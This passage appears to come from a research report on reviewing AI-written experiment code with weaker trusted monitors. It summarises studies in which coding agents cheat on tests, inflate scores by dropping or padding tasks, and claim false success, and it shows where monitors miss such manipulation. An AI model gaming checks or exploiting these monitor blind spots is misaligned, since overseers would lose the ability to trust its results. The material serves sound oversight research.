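The specification for this experiment called for rewording the training messages, so a reviewer can at least point to a sentence in it that the function violates. But it leaves many other choices open, including how many copies to make of each message, how closely a copy should follow its original, how long to train on the larger set, and what to do if the same message occurs twice in the original data. The agent makes these choices when it writes the code. Ordinary software often has the same gap. Barr and colleagues remark that practitioners write test plans but often no specification at all.

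When the specification leaves a choice open, several options may be defensible, and what looks like a bug can be part of the design. For example, *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that runs quick checks on models built with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. One check replaces a single item in a batch and looks for changes in the model's output for the other items. Two of the image models it tested, GCViT and CLIP, failed this check.

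A reviewer has to know what each model is meant to do to tell a bug from the design. A bug in one line of GCViT's code matched information from one image with parts of another, so the prediction for an image depended on which other images were in its batch. Neither the loss nor the accuracy curve would show this. CLIP's outputs are supposed to depend on the whole batch, because it learns by comparing every image in a batch with every caption.

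Sound code also contains many things that look like bugs but aren't. When Gwardys ran the checks on 103 unmodified models, nearly all from three major libraries, 31 received a warning or a failure. Almost all of these findings were accurate, but most described something harmless or deliberate, such as layers that start at zero. Of the four models that failed a check, only GCViT had a real defect.

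A typical research script is less polished than the code for a widely used model. It has commented-out blocks, unexplained constants, abandoned options and file names such as `final_v2_fixed`. A monitor that flags everything unusual will therefore flag nearly every experiment, and its flags will be useless.

### Noise, cost and degrees of harm

Unlike a sorting routine's output, an experiment's result varies with the random seed. The baseline's accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 88.9% over five seeds. A bug that lowered it by half a percentage point would leave most runs within that range, where they would not look wrong. *TTrace* (2025), a study of training spread over many processors, notes that a program with a silent bug can also have loss and gradient curves similar to those of a correct one.

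Random variation also causes false alarms. Some tools test machine-learning libraries by running the same operation on a CPU and a GPU and comparing the results. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, found that mismatches often have causes other than bugs, such as random numbers in the input, so people have to check the reports by hand.

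Rerunning the experiments would help, but it takes a lot of computation. The classifier's results table took ten training runs, five for each method, and testing one suspicion properly could mean repeating all of them. For a large language model, even one run can take weeks on thousands of processors. A reviewer usually has to decide from reading alone which suspicions justify a rerun.

Even a confirmed defect may not matter. A contest solution that fails on one valid input is wrong, but a flaw in an experiment can have any effect from negligible to decisive. By the previous section's estimate, near-copies of 10 test messages in the training set could add about 0.1 points to the gain, while near-copies of 800 could add 9.5. The faulty line might be the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs to know how many test messages were nearly copied to tell whether the result is misleading.

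The same problem appears in studies of real bugs. In one bug Gwardys examined, the code applied the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, before a loss function that already applies it. This only slowed training. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) uses a four-level scale to rate how much the bugs affected users' programs.

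### Flaws that lie between the parts

Sometimes every part of the code is correct and the combination is wrong. Gwardys describes a program that shuffled the inputs and their labels independently. Each shuffle worked, but afterwards most inputs had another input's label.

The same collection includes an accuracy computed on mismatched array shapes. The line responsible for such an error can look perfectly ordinary:

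```python
accuracy = (predictions == labels).mean()
```

If both arrays are flat lists of 1,000 values, this gives the right answer. But some models return their predictions as a column, an array with 1,000 rows and one entry in each. Numerical libraries then compare every prediction with every label, making a million comparisons instead of a thousand. If 95% of the messages are harmless and the classifier calls 95% of them harmless, the script prints 90.5% even if the classifier is guessing. The unit test from the first section, which has four predictions, three of them correct, still passes if it supplies flat lists, so the error appears only when the function receives the real model's predictions.

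In the leaky example, the function would have been correct if the file of copies had covered only the training messages. To find the error, a reviewer has to read both the function, which shows how the file is used, and the script that created the file, which shows what it contains. An experiment's write-up can also describe a method that the code doesn't follow. A program submitted to a programming contest can't have either kind of mismatch, because it has no data files or write-up of its own.

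### Counts of silent bugs

Many real bugs lie outside the model itself, as results from Gwardys's tool show. The tool tests a model with a single batch of data before training starts. Gwardys planted bugs in 191 models that he had not used to develop the tool, and the tool detected 78% of them. He then examined a published collection of 28 PyTorch problems that programmers had posted on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Of these, 13 caused an error message, 6 were questions and not bugs, and 9 were silent bugs. The tool could not detect six of the nine silent bugs, including the independent shuffles, the mismatched shapes and a running total of the loss that the program never reset.

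The result was similar for a second collection, of silent errors in training runs. The tool could not detect 15 of its 18 errors, including data lost in transfer between graphics processors, compiler bugs and a training loop that never cleared old gradients. Across both collections, only 6 of the 27 real silent bugs were of a kind the tool could detect, although it flagged all five that Gwardys could reproduce for it. He concludes that most real silent bugs are in the code around the model. Both collections are small, and the second includes many errors in distributed training and in the underlying software, so the exact share may differ in a typical experiment. But a reviewer who reads only the model definition will miss many silent bugs.

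Estimates of how many bugs are silent vary widely. *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (Manke, Wardat and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which more than 60% of the bugs in deep-learning programs were silent. In the Stack Overflow collection, 9 of 22 bugs were silent once the questions are removed. From 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a popular interface for building neural networks, Tambon and colleagues collected 77 silent bugs, or 7%. They kept only bugs that others had reproduced and the developers had fixed. These figures probably understate the problem, because a bug is counted only after someone notices it. *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs* (Hong, Sun and colleagues) describes silent bugs as harder to discover, locate and fix than bugs that stop the program.

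Experiments inherit silent bugs from the libraries they use. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 296 bug reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority over one year. In 57 of them, the compiler, which translates a model into faster code, had made the model produce wrong outputs without any warning. Crashes were only slightly more common. One of the wrong-output bugs kept a training run of the language model OLMo from converging. Five leading methods for testing compilers together detected only 33.8% of the wrong-output bugs in the paper's benchmark.

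The main obstacle is again the lack of an oracle, a way to tell whether the output is right. Zhang and colleagues sorted silent bugs in machine-learning libraries into nine categories, and eight of them had no general oracle. Their method uses a language model to write a specific test for each case, based on past bug reports. It found 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch, of which 74% were more than three years old. Comparing PyTorch's output on two kinds of processor would have missed 96% of the 31 bugs. PyTorch has an enormous number of users, so wide use alone does not expose silent bugs, and an experiment script that an agent has just written has not been tested even by use.

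### How this differs from finding backdoors

Earlier experiments on detecting backdoors, such as Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, mostly used short solutions to contest problems that pass the visible tests but fail on some hidden input. The task differs from reviewing an experiment in several ways:

| | Backdoor in a contest solution | Flaw in an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the code | One short program | Several scripts and libraries, with data, logs and a write-up |
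| Known right answer | Yes, for any valid input | Only for some of the parts |
| What counts as a flaw | Any wrong output on a valid input | A defect large enough to make the result misleading |
| Can more tests settle it? | Yes, once a test includes the right input | Often not, because nobody knows the right result |
| Honest examples | Short programs that solve the stated problem | Working scripts with shortcuts, leftovers and unexplained settings |

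Contest problems are also the best case for language models that judge code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, along with files that made it easy to cheat by copying the expected answers into the program or editing the tests. Other language models then read the problem statement and the finished program and judged whether the agent had cheated.

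Two of the agents, Codex and Claude Code, produced 290 submissions to the 145 problems whose statements and tests agreed on what a correct solution was. As a judge of these submissions, GPT-5 missed none of the known cheating and raised one false alarm, over a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter. Several older models did about as well. But the evidence on misses is thin, because only four or five of the two agents' 12 known cases of cheating across all 154 problems were on these 145. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only what a judge or another automatic check had flagged, so the count would not include cheating that got past all of them.

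The other nine problems were ambiguous. Some had several valid answers but tests that accepted only one, and others had tests that contradicted the problem statement. GPT-5 misjudged four of the same two agents' 18 submissions to these problems, compared with one of 290 on the clear problems. Gabor and colleagues considered nearly all of its disputed verdicts on ambiguous problems reasonable, since it was unclear what should count as cheating. Most experiments resemble these nine problems more than the other 145. The judge of an experiment usually has no complete statement of the task, no single short file to read, and no definition of misconduct that a few lines of code can clearly meet.

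Even in contests, the test cases that the researchers hid from the agents did not always distinguish shortcuts from honest attempts. In three instances, Claude Code wrote a program that used a shortcut instead of solving the general problem, and the program also passed the hidden tests. A few honest attempts failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. More thorough tests could fix this for a contest problem, since a correct solution exists to compare with.

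Some evidence suggests that judges do worse on larger tasks. Gabor and colleagues compare their *EvilGenie* results with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which looked for cheating in longer and more complex tasks. METR's false alarm rate was 4.6%, compared with 1% for GPT-5 in *EvilGenie*, though both missed 16.7% of known cases. Task complexity may explain the difference, but METR may also have counted shortcuts differently. They also cite a benchmark on which judges did substantially worse with real software projects than with contest problems. Neither comparison involves judging whether an experiment's result is sound, so they suggest that research code is harder to check but don't show how much harder.

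### Ways in which experiments are easier to check

Experiments are also easier to review in some ways. A flaw needs no trigger, unlike a backdoor, so it is active in the runs that produced the table. In the leaky example, a reviewer who prints a few training messages next to the most similar test messages will probably see the problem at once, whichever seed the script used.

People also have expectations about results, even when they don't know the exact answer. A classifier trained on random labels should do no better than guessing. A standard baseline should score about as well as it does elsewhere, which is how the weak fine-tuning baseline in the previous section was found. Tambon and colleagues describe a Keras user whose model had 100% accuracy after training but 50% after saving and reloading it. The user could tell something was wrong without knowing the correct accuracy, because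 saving and reloading a model shouldn't change it.

Researchers' expectations work best for catching large errors in familiar settings. A gain of 2.3 points from reworded messages is plausible, so it wouldn't alert anyone even if it were wrong. Researchers also have more reason to recheck a disappointing result than a welcome one, so errors that favor the result they hoped for, such as a safety method appearing to work, are more likely to survive.

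Another advantage is replication. If a second team writes its own code and gets the same gain, most coding errors in the first version are unlikely to explain it. But teams often use the same data and libraries, so flaws in those can affect both results. The DeepSpeed bug described in the previous section weakened the baselines of several papers. A laboratory could easily have the untrusted model write a second version, but that check would have the same weaknesses as self-review.

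Finally, many conclusions still hold despite a small error. If 5 of the 1,000 test messages have the wrong label, correcting them can change the classifier's gain by at most one point, so the new method would still be ahead by at least 1.3 points. The monitor therefore doesn't have to find every defect, only those that could account for much of the claimed effect.

This helps most when the effect is large. If the reworded copies had raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, few ordinary mistakes could explain the whole gain. Those that could, such as putting the test messages themselves into the training set, are among the easiest to look for. But many machine-learning papers report gains of only a few points. A weaker baseline, a lucky seed or a few hundred near-copies can each produce a gain of that size, and the cause may be a single line of code.

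## Choosing what the monitor reads

A monitor can find a faulty line only if it has the file containing that line, so the first decision in a review is which material to supply. This material can include the experiment's specification, code, logs, results (including the raw outputs behind the results table), write-up and sometimes the author model's reasoning, which is the text it produced while working out what to do.

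Different flaws appear in different places. Suppose the agent building the message classifier filters out all the long test messages, then tries 20 settings on the test set, editing the script by hand each time. The filter is visible in the code, but the 20 attempts appear only in the logs because the final script contains just the last setting. Without the specification, the monitor can't know that the group wanted all 1,000 test messages. The write-up may omit the filter, the attempts, and the requirement to use every message.

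Luo and colleagues found dataset changes that AI-written papers did not disclose. For one of these changes, the reason stated in the logs was to speed up training or prototyping.

### The same judge with and without logs and code

Luo and colleagues measured how much the extra material helps. They used projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 to assemble 200 cases for each of four flaws: poor choice of benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics, and post-hoc selection, which means running several versions and reporting the one with the best test score. Half of the cases for each flaw contained it. They inserted a flaw by hand where the systems had rarely or never produced it. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match.

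The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast 2025 model of the kind a laboratory might use as a trusted monitor. For each flaw, it received the task description, a list of rules for recognising that flaw, and either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. It answered yes or no and gave its reasons.

| Flaw | Recall, paper alone | False alarm rate, paper alone | Recall, logs and code added | False alarm rate, logs and code added |
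|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67.0% | 52.0% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Data leakage | 47.0% | 56.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% |
| Metric misuse | 42.0% | 44.0% | 76.0% | 29.0% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32.0% | 25.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the judge was right in 51.4% of cases, which is about chance. It flagged 47.0% of the flawed projects and 44.3% of the sound ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. For leakage, it flagged sound projects more often than flawed ones. This is understandable, because a leak inserted into the code and logs may leave no trace in the paper. With logs and code, the judge was right in 74.0% of cases, and it improved most on leakage.

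These leaks were very obvious, with the whole test set in the training data and logs that matched the code. The judge might well miss subtler leaks more often, such as reworded copies of test messages. Newer small models should do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on both kinds.

The remaining false alarms are a serious problem. Even when given all the material, the judge flagged 30.0% of the projects that did not have the flaw it was checking for. That rate is per flaw, so a project with none of the four flaws has four chances of a false alarm. If the alarms were independent, more than three-quarters of such projects would get at least one.

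The false alarms also suggest that missing material was only part of the judge's difficulty. Leakage of test data into training can be checked in the code, and its false alarm rate fell from 56.0% to 22.0%. The fairness of a benchmark choice is partly a matter of opinion, and its rate fell only from 52.0% to 42.0%. The rate for post-hoc selection did not fall at all. Sound projects also try things that don't work, so a fuller record may give a judge more to be suspicious of. The published prompt for post-hoc selection ends by asking about data leakage, apparently because of a copying error. If the judge received that prompt, it might have done better with the right question.

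The researchers added the logs and code together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. They credit the logs with exposing post-hoc selection, since logs list the runs that a paper leaves out, and the code with exposing leakage. That fits where each flaw occurs, but a team with room for only one has no measurement to help it choose.

### Comparing code with a written description

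The judge in that experiment knew which flaw to look for. A more general method is to compare what a group set out to do with what its code does. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, tested language models on 635 mismatches between scientific papers and their code. Of these, 92 are real and come from problems that users reported on GitHub and from researchers' attempts to reproduce published papers. GPT-5 created the other 543 by changing the code of other papers, usually by a few lines.

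In one real case, a paper defines a model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct. Its code takes the maximum instead of the mean, so a single correct answer gives full confidence. The program runs normally and nobody would notice the error from the output, but anyone who compares the formula with the function can see it at once.

The researchers gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked for a list of mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real ones, or 43 of 92. This figure doesn't show how many of a model's reports were wrong, because a model can also report a genuine mismatch that nobody had recorded. For 20 papers, the researchers therefore checked the additional reports of three models by hand. They pooled the ones they confirmed with the known mismatches, which made 129 in total:

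| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were usually right when they reported a mismatch, but they missed about half of those in the pool. They probably miss a larger share of all mismatches, since the pool contains only those that people already knew about or that one of these three models found. In a second evaluation of all 22 models on the same pool, the highest recall was 63.6%. A person should look at any mismatch that a monitor of this quality reports, but a review that finds none is only weak evidence that the code follows the description.

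Recall on mismatches also differs from recall on flaws, because Baumgärtner and Gurevych left out ordinary bugs and some of the mismatches they included may not change a paper's conclusions. The strongest models of late 2026 would presumably find more of the mismatches, but a trusted monitor is usually an older or weaker model.

When the models had only the code and not the paper describing it, the average recall of the eight best models on real mismatches fell from 39.9% to 20.8%. They could still find some mismatches because many repositories contain a summary of the paper, and because a model may remember a published paper from its training. A new experiment is not in any model's training data, so a monitor reviewing one without a specification may lose even more recall.

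### Writing the specification before the code

Baumgärtner and Gurevych sorted the mismatches into steps that the code carries out differently from the paper, steps that the code leaves out, and code components that the paper doesn't mention. GPT-5 found 68.0% of the altered steps and 70.1% of the missing ones, but only 51.6% of the unmentioned components. The eight best models all did worst on unmentioned components.

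The researchers' explanation is that a model can check whether the code contains each step a paper describes, but it can't use the paper to check details the paper doesn't mention. All code has such details, such as a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and nearly all of them are harmless. To find the one that matters, a model has to judge every such detail without any text to compare it with.

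Several of the flaws described earlier are additions of this kind, including the filter that drops long test messages. If the write-up never mentions message length, it doesn't conflict with the filter. If the agent produces the write-up after the code, it can also describe the filter as part of the design. The code and the description then match, but the accuracy is still too high.

A specification that exists before the code can't adapt to it in this way. The people who want the result should write it, or at least approve it, and keep it where the untrusted model can't edit it. They should also word it so that a harmful addition contradicts something:

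| Loose wording | Wording that a flaw would contradict |
|---|---|
| Evaluate on the test set | Evaluate on all 1,000 test messages and remove none |
| Add reworded copies to the training data | Split first, then reword only messages in the training set |
| Compare with the baseline | Give both methods the same number of training updates and the same settings search |
| Report the accuracy | Report the mean, lowest and highest accuracy over seeds 0 to 4 |

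Nobody can foresee every choice, so the specification can end with a general rule that the author must record any other decision that could affect the result, and the reason for it. An unrecorded filter then breaks a rule, whatever its purpose. The models did much better when they had a text to compare with, so this rule should make additions easier to find, but *SCICOQA* did not test such a rule.

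The group also has to decide how far the code can depart from its description before the monitor should flag it. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model compares a paper's method section with the code. The model allows the paper to omit implementation details and flags a mismatch only if the paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm. That standard is reasonable for checking whether a paper describes the right method, but it would miss the message filter and many other one-line flaws.

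Specifications contain mistakes too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) had an automated auditor compare scientific code with written instructions, then examined 20 of its flags on code that had passed scientists' tests. Some pointed to real differences between the code and the instructions, and others to contradictions within the instructions. A flag may therefore mean that the group should correct the specification rather than the code.

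### When a paper gives its own flaw away

One case seems to contradict the poor results with papers alone. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six language models a 2021 paper about recognising rescue gestures in drone video, without the code. The dataset was filmed with six people and split into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and the reported test accuracy was 99.09%. All six models concluded that the same people were probably in both sets, which would make the accuracy a poor guide to how well the system recognises gestures from new people.

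The models succeeded because the evidence was in the text. The paper gives the number of people and describes the split, and a reader who knows that frames from one person resemble each other can infer the flaw. In their experiment, by contrast, Luo and colleagues had put the leak in the code. A reviewer who reads only the paper can catch a flaw that its authors didn't recognise, but only if they described the step that contains it.

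The test was also easy to pass. Varga asked the models specifically about data leakage and directed them to the learning curves and the table of classification errors, both of which looked suspiciously good. He chose a paper he already considered flawed and included no sound paper for comparison, so a model that reported leakage in every paper would also have passed. This is plausible, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reported leakage in 56.0% of leak-free projects when it had only the paper.

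The same paper contained a second leak, which only one of the six models, GLM-5, pointed out. The paper reports keeping the version of its classifier with the highest test accuracy, which means the test set was used for selection. Varga notes that a single case can't show how well the approach works in general. Still, this case suggests that a monitor should read the write-up when there is room for it, because the check takes little effort and sometimes finds a problem.

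### Why more text can make a review worse

Logs and code help the monitor a lot, but giving it everything has a drawback, because models find less in longer inputs. The median paper in *SCICOQA* has about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the median codebase has about 39,000.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych grouped the mismatches by where the last relevant file appeared in the model's input. When that file was within the first 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 found 77.5% of the mismatches. When it came after 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 found 50.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64.4% to 37.3%, and GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model, from 60.1% to 26.9%. Nearly all of these inputs fit in the context windows of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so when those two models missed a mismatch, the relevant files were almost always in their input. Large codebases may also be harder to understand, which could explain part of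 the fall.

Logs can be far longer than code. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) found that monitors miss more in very long records of an agent's work, especially in the middle. Repeated checks along the way, more reasoning and reminders help only partly. Models differ greatly in how well they handle long inputs. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were almost perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, which could not have been predicted from their short-session scores. A group should therefore test its monitor on inputs as long as the ones it will have to read.

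Most of a training log is of little use to a reviewer. A simple script can reduce it to a list with one line per run, giving the start and end times, settings, seed, data files, number of examples and scores. In the classifier example, the list would show all 20 attempts on the test set, while the results table reports only one. The untrusted model should not write this list, because it could leave runs out. For the same reason, the system that runs the experiments should record the logs and store them where the untrusted model can't change them.

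Long code can go to the monitor in portions, each with the specification, which is usually short. The code should be divided according to how data moves through it, not by folder. Otherwise, the monitor could see the leaky function from the previous section in one portion and the script that creates its file of copies in another, and approve both.

### What the author's reasoning adds

Some AI systems show their reasoning as they work, and it can reveal a flaw directly. For example, if an agent writes that it will fit the word weights on all the messages because that is simpler, the monitor can go to the line of code that does this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a separate model looked for reward hacking by coding agents. The model caught substantially more when it could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. A weaker model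 also successfully monitored a stronger one in this way.

Reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor only if the reasoning contains the relevant information. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) studied models whose training had rewarded something other than what the instructions asked for. The models' reasoning often restated the instructions while the output departed from them. Some models reasoned about staying within a word limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the departures on average.

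A more capable monitor did only slightly better. It helped when the reasoning included something it could check, such as a draft of the program the model was about to submit, but not when the reasoning had shrunk to a few uninformative words. Counting the words in the answers would have caught every overlong one, so reading the reasoning does not replace reading the output.

A monitor should therefore treat the agent's reasoning as a source of leads. An admitted shortcut is good evidence of a flaw, but the monitor should still check for leakage even if the agent writes that it has done so. Reading the code before the reasoning should make a confident explanation less likely to influence the verdict, though none of these studies compared the two orders. Laboratories should also keep the monitor's verdicts on reasoning out of the agents' training, because reasoning can stop being informative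 once agents learn from such verdicts.

### An order of priority when space is short

If the monitor can't reliably read everything, the group has to choose. The evidence above favors supplying a specification, and supplying code and logs over a paper alone. No study has compared full rankings, so the order below is partly a matter of judgment:

1. The specification, the author's record of other decisions, and the results table. These are short, and the monitor will compare everything else with them.
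2. The code that leads from the raw data to the reported numbers, in the exact version that produced them. This includes loading, filtering, splitting, training both methods, choosing settings and computing the metric.
3. The list of all runs, including the failed and abandoned ones.
4. The number of examples after each step, with a few training examples and raw outputs. A few hundred tokens of these can reveal a missing part of the test set or an answer format that the code doesn't recognise.
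5. The parts of the full logs around errors, warnings and changes of plan, where placeholder results and substitute datasets tend to originate.
6. The write-up and the remaining code, such as the model definition.
7. The author's reasoning, starting with the parts about data and evaluation.

Item 2 requires somebody to work out which files matter, and the easiest way is to work backwards from the results table. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a checklist in which authors link each figure or table to the code that produces it, with one row for each, and an AI agent uses the checklist to guide its audit. An untrusted model could fill in the same form, as long as each entry is checked against the logs to confirm that the named script wrote the number. The auditing system in *Beyond the Text* (2026) uses a paper's claims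 to decide which code to read, and also runs the code where it can.

The order in which the monitor reads the material should depend on the suspected problem. If the agent may have reported only its best run, the monitor should read the list of runs before the code. If the result looks too good for the method, reading the training examples and raw outputs may be the quickest check.

For many experiments, the first four items should fit within the range where models did best. The median codebase in *SCICOQA* was only slightly longer than 32,000 tokens, and the code behind one results table is usually a fraction of its codebase. If that code is still too long for the monitor to read reliably, the group can send the experiment back and ask for a shorter version before anyone relies on the result.

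## Choosing a monitor weaker than the code's author

A monitor can have every file it needs and still miss a flaw because it isn't capable enough to interpret them. Weaker models are likely to miss flaws this way more often, but their weakness is a large part of the reason for trusting them. How weak a monitor can be and still be useful depends on the review task.

### The skills a review needs

Reviewing an experiment takes several skills, and a model may be good at one and poor at another. For the classifier script that leaks reworded test messages into training, they are:

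| Skill | What it means for the classifier |
|---|---|
| Reading the code | Seeing that the function draws its copies from a file covering all 10,000 messages |
| Knowing the method | Recognising that a copy of a test message counts as a test message |
| Foreseeing the effect | Working out that 800 near-copies could produce the whole gain, while 10 could not |
| Telling manipulation from error | Judging whether the agent used the wrong file by accident |

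Smaller models can come close to larger ones at reading code. In the *SCICOQA* tests on comparing papers with their code, GPT-5 Mini found as many real mismatches as any larger model. Gaps in knowledge of experimental method are harder to make up for. A model that has never learned why two methods being compared should get the same number of training updates can follow every line of a script that breaks this rule and not notice the problem.

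To tell a misleading flaw from a harmless one, a monitor must predict how the flaw will affect the experiment's result. A monitor that can't do this will either flag every oddity or pass anything it can't connect to the result. The ability to tell manipulation from error matters least, since a person can look into the motive after confirming the flaw.

### When checking is easier than writing

Finding the leak in the classifier experiment is easier than writing the experiment, because a reviewer only has to trace one file back to the messages it came from. The evidence is in two places and is conclusive.

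Other flaws leave no such evidence. If the new method gets more training updates than the baseline, the reviewer has to think of a comparison that the author should have run, which is closer to designing an experiment than to reading one. The reviewer also has to check every line, since a single mistake on any of them can spoil a result.

A reviewer who understands less than the author may also rely too much on the author's account. Kezendirane cites work by Advani on agents that report success when the records contradict them. No AI judge had an AUC above 0.65 on one benchmark or above 0.54 on another. The judges relied on surface signs such as a confident closing statement instead of checking what the agent had changed.

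### Three monitors on the same 60 episodes

Kezendirane's own study directly tests how much a monitor's ability matters. It uses the record-keeping task described earlier, in which an agent matches orders with deliveries. In the main experiment, each episode had four required orders and two irrelevant ones. The agent's visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, so it could raise the score by removing orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work.

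Kezendirane labeled the episodes with a program instead of relying on anyone's opinion. The program replayed each recorded action in a fresh copy of the simulator, undid any manipulation in the final state, and recomputed the score. Suppose an agent completes two of four orders and removes the other two from its list. It scores 100%, but restoring the missing orders lowers the score to 50%, so the removal had inflated it. If an honest agent enters two wrong quantities and marks all four orders complete, it also scores 100% with half the work right. There is no manipulation to undo, so the program labels the episode an honest failure.

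The agent was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Its 60 episodes included 14 attempts at manipulation, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. The other two contained only a different trick and did not count. Three monitors read the records: the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B itself, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable commercial model. When they attempted the task themselves, they completed 0, 2 and 9 of 10 episodes respectively.

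Each monitor worked with two prompts. The narrow one defined manipulation as the two actions above, and the broad one as anything that raises the score without real progress. The AUC compares the manipulation attempts with the 29 honest failures whose scores were also too high:

| Monitor | Prompt | Attempts flagged (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Narrow | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
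| Llama 3B | Broad | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | Narrow | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B | Broad | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini | Narrow | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini | Broad | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |

Changing the prompt did little to help the 8B monitor tell manipulation from honest failure. With the broad prompt, it missed 10 of the 14 manipulation attempts. With the narrow one, it caught 13 but also flagged more than half of the honest failures. Gemini raised few false alarms with either prompt.

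The broad prompt was the main test that Kezendirane had registered in advance, so the figures to compare are 0.64 for the 8B monitor (95% interval 0.53 to 0.77) and 0.80 for Gemini (0.66 to 0.93). Both are uncertain, mainly because there were only 14 attempts. The comparison is somewhat stronger than the intervals suggest because both monitors read identical inputs. Gemini caught the four attempts that the 8B monitor caught and five others, with one false alarm. The two models also differ in size, design and training data, so greater ability may not be the only reason for Gemini's better result.

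Gemini did well at judging an author much weaker than itself, but in trusted-model review the monitor is weaker than the author. The 8B monitor judged episodes produced by the same 8B model. Only the 3B monitor was weaker than the author, and its AUC was close to chance. The study suggests that a monitor needs some minimum skill at the task, but it has no example of a monitor succeeding against a stronger author.

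The task also doesn't involve machine-learning code. The records were short, the agent had only ten tools, and the monitors were supposed to let honest failures pass. The AUC of 0.80 therefore doesn't estimate how well a monitor would do on experiment code. The basic trick of changing what goes into a fraction does carry over, because a script that drops the long test messages does the same thing.

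The 8B monitor also raised many false alarms. In a later study with 300 episodes from the 3B agent, the 8B monitor with the narrow prompt flagged 48% of the honest failures and 35% of the honest successes. Nearly all of those failures had a visible score below the agent's real progress, so the monitor can't have been reacting to inflated scores. It seems to have treated ordinary work as suspicious.

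Giving the monitors more evidence didn't help either. The results above come from monitors that received the full record and a computed list of what each action had changed. Without that list, the 8B monitor with the narrow prompt flagged 10 honest failures instead of 20, but caught 10 attempts instead of 13. With the broad prompt, Gemini caught 11 attempts without the list and 9 with it.

### Describing a step without seeing its effect

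Kezendirane also tested a trick that no prompt mentioned, in which the agent adds unrequested orders to its list and completes them. If the agent has correctly completed two of the four required orders, its score should be 50%. If it also adds and completes two extra orders, it has completed four of six, and its score rises to 67%.

Gemini flagged none of the 5 scripted episodes containing this trick, and none of 25 more in a replication. Its explanations usually mentioned the extra work, as 82 of 100 did in the replication. Gemini missed the trick even with the broad prompt, whose definition covered it. With that prompt and no list of changes, it flagged 7 of 25 honest comparison episodes, so it rated some honest work as more suspicious than the manipulation.

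The 8B monitor, with the narrow prompt and no list of changes, flagged all 25 episodes with the trick and none of the 25 honest ones. But it gave the same false reason for every flag, that the agent had removed required orders. A person who checked the record for a removal would find none and might dismiss a correct flag. All the episodes with the trick came from one script, so the perfect separation may not extend to other cases.

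The same thing can happen in an experiment. In the earlier example, the classifier labels 88.2% of the 1,000 test messages correctly, and 95% of the short ones. If the script adds 1,000 more short messages to the test set, the measured accuracy rises to 91.6%, although the classifier is the same. A monitor might correctly read the line that adds them and approve it, since more test data is usually good. Gemini ran with minimal thinking in this study, and Kezendirane did not test whether more would have helped.

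### Newer models are not always better judges

If reading the code isn't enough, switching to a newer model may not solve the problem, because models can get better at writing code without getting equally better at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals to which a researcher confidently gave clearly different scores.

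Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, only slightly more than guessing could explain. No other model scored clearly above chance, and the lowest-scoring one agreed about 41% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although Opus 5 was newer than Fable 5 and among the strongest models at general agent work.

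With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models, but it does give some idea of how their judgments go wrong. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5's score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, but it was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test.

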